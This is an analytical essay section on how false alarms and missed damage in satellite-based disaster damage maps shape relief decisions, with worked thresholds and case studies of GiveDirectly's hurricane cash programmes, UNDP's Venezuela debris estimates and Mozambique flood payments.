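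*Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026) describes a system that also judges whether roads are open. Its developers chose the road cut-off that gave the best average F1 score on labelled examples, and the system classes every road that scores below it as clear. F1 gives a false alarm (a clear road classed as blocked) the same weight as a miss (a blocked road classed as clear). But a miss could leave a convoy stuck on a mountainside, while a false alarm means a detour. The best cut-off depends on how long the detour is, and labelled images don't contain that information.

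### Which error hurts most in each kind of relief

In search and rescue, missed damage is usually the worse error, because nobody can make up for it a week later. But teams are scarce, and a false alarm takes up time that a team could have spent at a collapsed building. Suppose the teams in the example can reach 200 homes on the first day. If they choose from the homes the map marks as damaged, they will find about 89 damaged ones, compared with 20 if they choose at random. The map is worth using, even though more than half of the visits are false alarms.

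After five days the teams will have visited every marked home, but not the 570 damaged homes the map missed. A coordinator who relied on the map alone would leave those until last. Calls from neighbours and relatives can reveal some of them, so it makes sense to keep some teams free to respond to calls. The map also can't show which damaged homes have people inside.

When an agency sends inspectors, the harm from missed damage depends on what happens to the homes not marked as damaged. *A Resilience-based Method for Prioritizing Post-event Building Inspections* (2019) adds up the engineer's fee for each visit after an earthquake and the cost of harm from wrong safety ratings. If an unsafe building gets too good a rating, residents may return and die there. The method assigns separate costs to homes, commercial buildings and critical facilities, so the same probability of damage can justify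 a visit to a hospital but not to a warehouse.

Suppose inspectors will eventually reach every home in the example, so a miss only means that a family waits three weeks longer. If that delay is as bad as five wasted visits, the threshold is 17%, and starting with the marked homes is the right policy. But if the authorities let families return to any unmarked home, C_M includes the risk of death and could easily exceed 15 wasted visits. If it does, inspectors need to see every home before families return.

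With cash grants, the two errors are closer in cost. If a charity paid $1,000 to every marked home, $540,000 of its $970,000 would go to households with undamaged homes, and 570 households with damaged homes would get nothing. But the misdirected money isn't all wasted, because a poor family with a sound roof may have lost a week's wages and a freezer full of food. Suppose a $1,000 grant is worth $2,000 to a family with a damaged home and $600 to other families. A false alarm then costs $400 and a miss costs $1,000, so the threshold is 29% and the charity should pay the marked households. If the grant were worth nothing to a family with an undamaged home, the threshold would be 50%, and the charity should ask for a photograph before paying.

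Planners who order tents or trucks need a total, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The example map marks 970 homes when 1,000 are damaged, which looks like excellent accuracy but is luck. If 5,000 homes were damaged, the same map would mark 2,450, and if only 100 were, it would mark 637. A planner who knows the error rates can correct the total:

damaged homes ≈ (marked homes − (1 − specificity) × all homes) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

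This gives (970 − 600) ÷ 0.37 = 1,000, but the result is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. A planner who assumed 92% instead of 94% would get about 490, and one who assumed 95% would get about 1,240. False alarms therefore matter a great deal in planning when damage is rare, even though no single one does any harm. For debris, the size of the missed buildings also matters, because one block of flats can leave more rubble than a street of bungalows.

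### Cash grants after hurricanes

The best-documented use of damage maps to distribute aid is by GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor people money without conditions. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped 6x our disaster response speed* (2023) describes its programme after Hurricanes Fiona and Ian in 2022. The team labelled about 500 buildings in aerial photographs as damaged or undamaged, and Google's SKAI used these labels to score damage to hundreds of thousands more. GiveDirectly combined the scores with poverty and population figures for each census block group, a small statistical area. Propel, whose app helps people manage food benefits, then invited its users in the chosen areas to enrol.

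The charity has since run similar programmes after other storms, including Hurricanes Helene and Melissa.

| Programme | How GiveDirectly chose the places | Households | Payment | First payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona and Ian, 2022 | Damage, poverty and population by block group | 4,748 | $700 | Within weeks |
| Helene, first round, 2024 | "High damage" block groups | 1,462 | $1,000 | About four weeks after the storm |
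| Helene, second round, 2025 | Five rural counties | 639 | $2,200 | Nine months after the storm |
| Melissa, 2025 | Seven communities, partly from SKAI's results | Over 2,500 | $650 | 14 days after the storm |

In the 2022 programme, users did not have to prove that their own home was damaged. A family with an intact roof could receive money because its block group was badly hit, while a family with a ruined home in a lightly damaged block group got no invitation. Paying by area makes sense when a map is more reliable for neighbourhoods than for single buildings, but it causes both kinds of error even if the map is perfect.

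The map also accounts for only part of the speed in the title. In 2017, GiveDirectly took seven months to find and pay 6,363 people after two hurricanes. The new programme cut assessment from weeks on foot to a few hours of image analysis, but it also cut enrolment from 25 minutes in person to three minutes on a phone.

Enrolling people through an app excludes many families before an error in the damage map could. The Propel app serves 5 million of the 22 million households that receive food benefits, and undocumented migrants don't qualify for those benefits, according to *AI is being used to send some households impacted by Helene* (Aoun Angueira, 2024). After Helene, some communities in North Carolina had no phone signal and no electricity to charge phones. A GiveDirectly manager quoted in the article acknowledged these gaps and said enrolling some people in person would help, if the charity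 had the money.

*Cash as Recovery* (Hamilton, Stith and colleagues, 2025) evaluated both rounds of cash aid after Helene. About 40% of the first-round recipients who answered the survey lived in Buncombe County, home to Asheville, the region's largest city. Only 3% lived in Yancey County, although it ranked second among the state's 100 counties on the researchers' index of need, which combined poverty, power cuts and landslides. GiveDirectly designed the second round to reach rural counties, including Yancey, but that money arrived in June 2025.

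Other causes are at least as likely as the damage map to explain this. A charity for Asheville and Buncombe County was a main funder of the first round, which may have limited where the money could go. Buncombe also ranked first on the researchers' own index, which doesn't measure damage to buildings. Nobody has compared SKAI's results with inspections in the two counties.

The second round used no damage map, since eligibility depended only on the county, and its error was more obvious. About 20% of respondents said they lived in Burke County, which wasn't one of the five eligible counties. If the same share held for all 639 recipients, about 125 grants, worth some $275,000, went outside the target area. Some of these families may have moved after the storm, and many probably needed the money. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on speed and ease may have led to flaws in how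 the programme worked.

GiveDirectly's *How we got $650 to 2,500+ families 14 days after Jamaica’s storm* (2026) reports that most recipients in Jamaica knew someone who had received nothing but whom they believed was eligible. The usual reasons were missing documents, older people's lack of access to phones, and sign-up links that expired before people trusted them. 74% of recipients had received no other aid. A family the programme missed may well have had none either, so missed damage does much more harm there than where several agencies are working.

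### Relief and debris planning in Venezuela

After the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, Catholic Relief Services and its local partner, Caritas Venezuela, used HASTE's maps to find heavily damaged areas and decide where to help first. OCHA passed the analysis on to other relief organisations. Ya Libnan, which takes this account from a Microsoft report, adds that the account doesn't establish how many lives the maps saved. The account also omits which places the two charities chose and where they would have gone without the maps, so it is unknown how any errors in the maps affected relief.

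Robyn Fieser, a Catholic Relief Services worker, reached the country on 9 July and found whole blocks of buildings "pancaked onto themselves". Christian quotes her in *‘Keep Venezuelans in your hearts’ after earthquakes, says Catholic relief worker* as saying the damage was "a lot worse than expected". Her expectation could equally have come from news reports or from a map, but overhead images can understate collapses of this kind.

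UNDP's use of its RAPIDA system is better documented. According to UNDP's *The power of data* (2026), the results helped rank municipalities and critical infrastructure, deploy engineering teams and plan debris removal. The system combines damage detected in images with models of the shaking and of the buildings exposed to it, so it can estimate some damage that satellites don't show.

Five days after the earthquakes, UNDP (2026) released the first debris estimate of 1.2 million tonnes, with about 915,000 from buildings and most of the rest from household goods. It called the figure preliminary and expected field assessments to change it. On 24 July, UNDP (2026) raised the estimate to 2.1 million tonnes after field surveys, drone flights and new data from partners. The additional 0.9 million tonnes would fill a 20-tonne truck 45,000 times.

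Part of that rise reflects wider coverage rather than errors in the first map, because the June figure covered only La Guaira state, while the July one also included the Capital District. UNDP's announcement doesn't give separate totals. The first estimate for La Guaira could have been anywhere from right, if the Capital District accounted for the whole increase, to about 43% too low, if it added almost nothing. Planners in La Guaira could therefore have been short of up to nearly half the trucks and dumping sites they needed. By 24 July clearance had begun and the larger figure had become the basis for national planning, so the early estimate probably did limited harm.

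The financial estimates differed by much more. Two days after the earthquakes, UNDP (2026) estimated direct damage, excluding infrastructure, at $6.7 billion, with a range of $4.7 billion to $8.7 billion. In July the UN published a new estimate of $37 billion, according to UN Geneva's *Venezuela quake* (2026). *Analytical estimate of damages caused by the June 24, 2026 earthquakes*, from the UN's disaster risk agency, UNDRR, attributes $24 billion of this to buildings, nearly three times the top of UNDP's range. Both estimates come from models, and UNDRR offers its own only as an order of magnitude. But a donor who assumed the damage had to fall within UNDP's range could have planned for far too little.

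An early estimate also affects where later evidence is collected. In July, UNDP and the government flew drones over the areas RAPIDA had prioritised. If RAPIDA had underestimated the damage in a neighbourhood, they would have been less likely to fly drones there and find the mistake. A few flights over randomly chosen low-priority areas would check cheaply for such mistakes.

### Places the map covers badly

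Weighing false alarms against missed damage requires a probability for every building, but some buildings have no estimate. Robinson and colleagues warn that footprints from an old base map can leave out recent buildings, and informal settlements grow quickly. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 homes in the example are in an informal settlement, including 400 of the 1,000 damaged ones. With complete footprints, the settlement would get 28% of the map's marks. If half its homes have no footprint, it gets 16%. Because the settlement has 40% of the damaged homes, an agency that distributed tarpaulins according to the marks would send it less than half its proportionate share.

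Cloud causes the same problem. It hid more than half the buildings in Jamaica's Black River area. An agency should give a hidden home the average probability of damage for its surroundings instead of treating it as undamaged. If half of the visible homes nearby are damaged, a hidden home has roughly a 50% chance of damage, compared with 44% for a marked home in the example. Teams should then go there before many of the places marked on the map. The estimate will be poor if the storm hit the hidden area differently from its surroundings, but it is nearly always better than assuming no damage.

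Rural areas may also lose aid when agencies combine damage data with poverty data. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) simulated aid programmes that used satellite data to choose the poorest fifth of a country's regions. In eight countries, including Colombia, Kenya and India, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than they would have if survey data had been used. In the Philippines and the United States, they received 2 to 3 points more. This study comes closest to measuring how a map's errors shift aid between places, but it concerns poverty maps and simulated payments. GiveDirectly's American programmes used government poverty data, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

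An agency can partly compensate by treating missed damage as more harmful where people have fewer resources to recover. Qehaja reports that after two cyclones struck Madagascar in February 2026, UNDP used RAPIDA to identify places where people already lacked basic services and adequate housing. Raising C_M for such a place lowers the decision threshold, so it would qualify for help with weaker evidence of damage.

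### Evidence that map errors misdirected aid

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to trace an error on an automated damage map to a household that received aid by mistake or went without it. Estimates of these errors' effects therefore rely mostly on error rates and assumptions, as in the 10,000-home example.

The nearest documented cases involve other kinds of mistake. In Lake Charles, described earlier, people misread drone images, and owners lost houses they could have repaired. In Mozambique, GiveDirectly sent $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 villages because a Google model predicted that rivers would flood there during Cyclone Freddy. GiveDirectly reports that severe floods never reached those villages, while some nearby villages it had not enrolled were flooded. It expected the cyclone to hit hardest far to the north but couldn't pay anyone there because it had enrolled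 people only in a small area.

About $940,000 therefore went to places it wasn't meant for. GiveDirectly points out that 90% of the recipients had lived through a significant flood in the previous year, and that money helps very poor people in any case. That is a fair argument for a low C_F, but other villages still flooded without getting help, and the same argument could excuse almost any targeting error.

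GiveDirectly could run a proper study without much difficulty after the next storm by surveying a random sample of poor households inside and outside the areas it chose, asking about damage, and comparing the answers with the map and its payment records. Its Jamaican survey covered more than 1,000 people, but all were recipients, so it couldn't measure how many damaged households the programme had missed.

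Appeals would provide similar evidence and also reduce the harm. GiveDirectly, UNDP and the two Catholic charities describe no way for people outside the chosen areas to challenge a decision. GiveDirectly has discussed adding open applications and in-person enrolment, which would let some of those people apply. If missed damage is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 17%. If appeals corrected 60% of the misses quickly and at little expense, the average miss would be only twice as harmful as a false alarm, and the threshold would rise to 33%. An agency with a good appeals process can therefore be stricter about whom it pays automatically, although people without a phone, papers or road access are the least likely to appeal.

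Applications also have drawbacks. Many of the people Hamilton and colleagues interviewed described the process at FEMA, the US federal disaster agency, as slow and confusing, and one had sent in more documents and heard nothing for three months. Aoun Angueira also quotes Chris Smith, who used to manage FEMA's aid to individuals. Smith thought that technology could help the agency identify need faster, but warned that the public would want to know how a government had decided who got help. A charity can tell a donor that the map was roughly right, but an official needs a better explanation for a family with no roof.

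### What waiting for a better map costs

Supporters of fast publication say that all these calculations leave out the cost of delay. Qehaja argues that every hour spent establishing a credible picture can mean a longer wait before a road reopens or a hospital gets its repairs. The decision rule can take this into account. Suppose that the example map is ready on the first day and finds 430 damaged homes, and that two more days of checking would raise this to 600. If reaching a home two days later loses a share *d* of the benefit, waiting is better only when

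600 × (1 − d) > 430

which means that *d* must be below about 28%. For people trapped under rubble, two days probably cost far more than that. For debris that trucks will start to move in three weeks, they cost almost nothing.

An agency can use both maps, though, acting on the 430 homes immediately and adding the other 170 on the third day. This is better than waiting unless the false alarms use up its teams or money in the meantime. A charity that would pay out its whole budget at once has more reason to wait than a rescue team, because the team can drive to another street but the money is hard to get back.

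The evidence on cash suggests a short delay does little harm. In Jamaica, 94% of recipients said the money came at just the right time, although GiveDirectly's first payments took 14 days and it aims for five. GiveDirectly concluded that faster payments might not have sped up recovery, because the markets for building materials weren't yet working normally. In North Carolina, some people who received money within weeks thought it would have helped more if it had come slightly sooner, and one had been struggling to get food and supplies. Others thought a slight delay would have helped them spend it better. Hamilton and colleagues found no clear differences in later finances, housing or food security between recipients in the first and second rounds, but the second group received more than twice as much money and lived in different places, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing.

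Haste can also cause misses. Many Jamaicans at first thought the cash offer was a scam and believed it only after their neighbours had been paid, by which time some sign-up links had expired. A charity that publishes a map early and corrects it later has to keep enrolment open long enough for the families on the corrected map to join.
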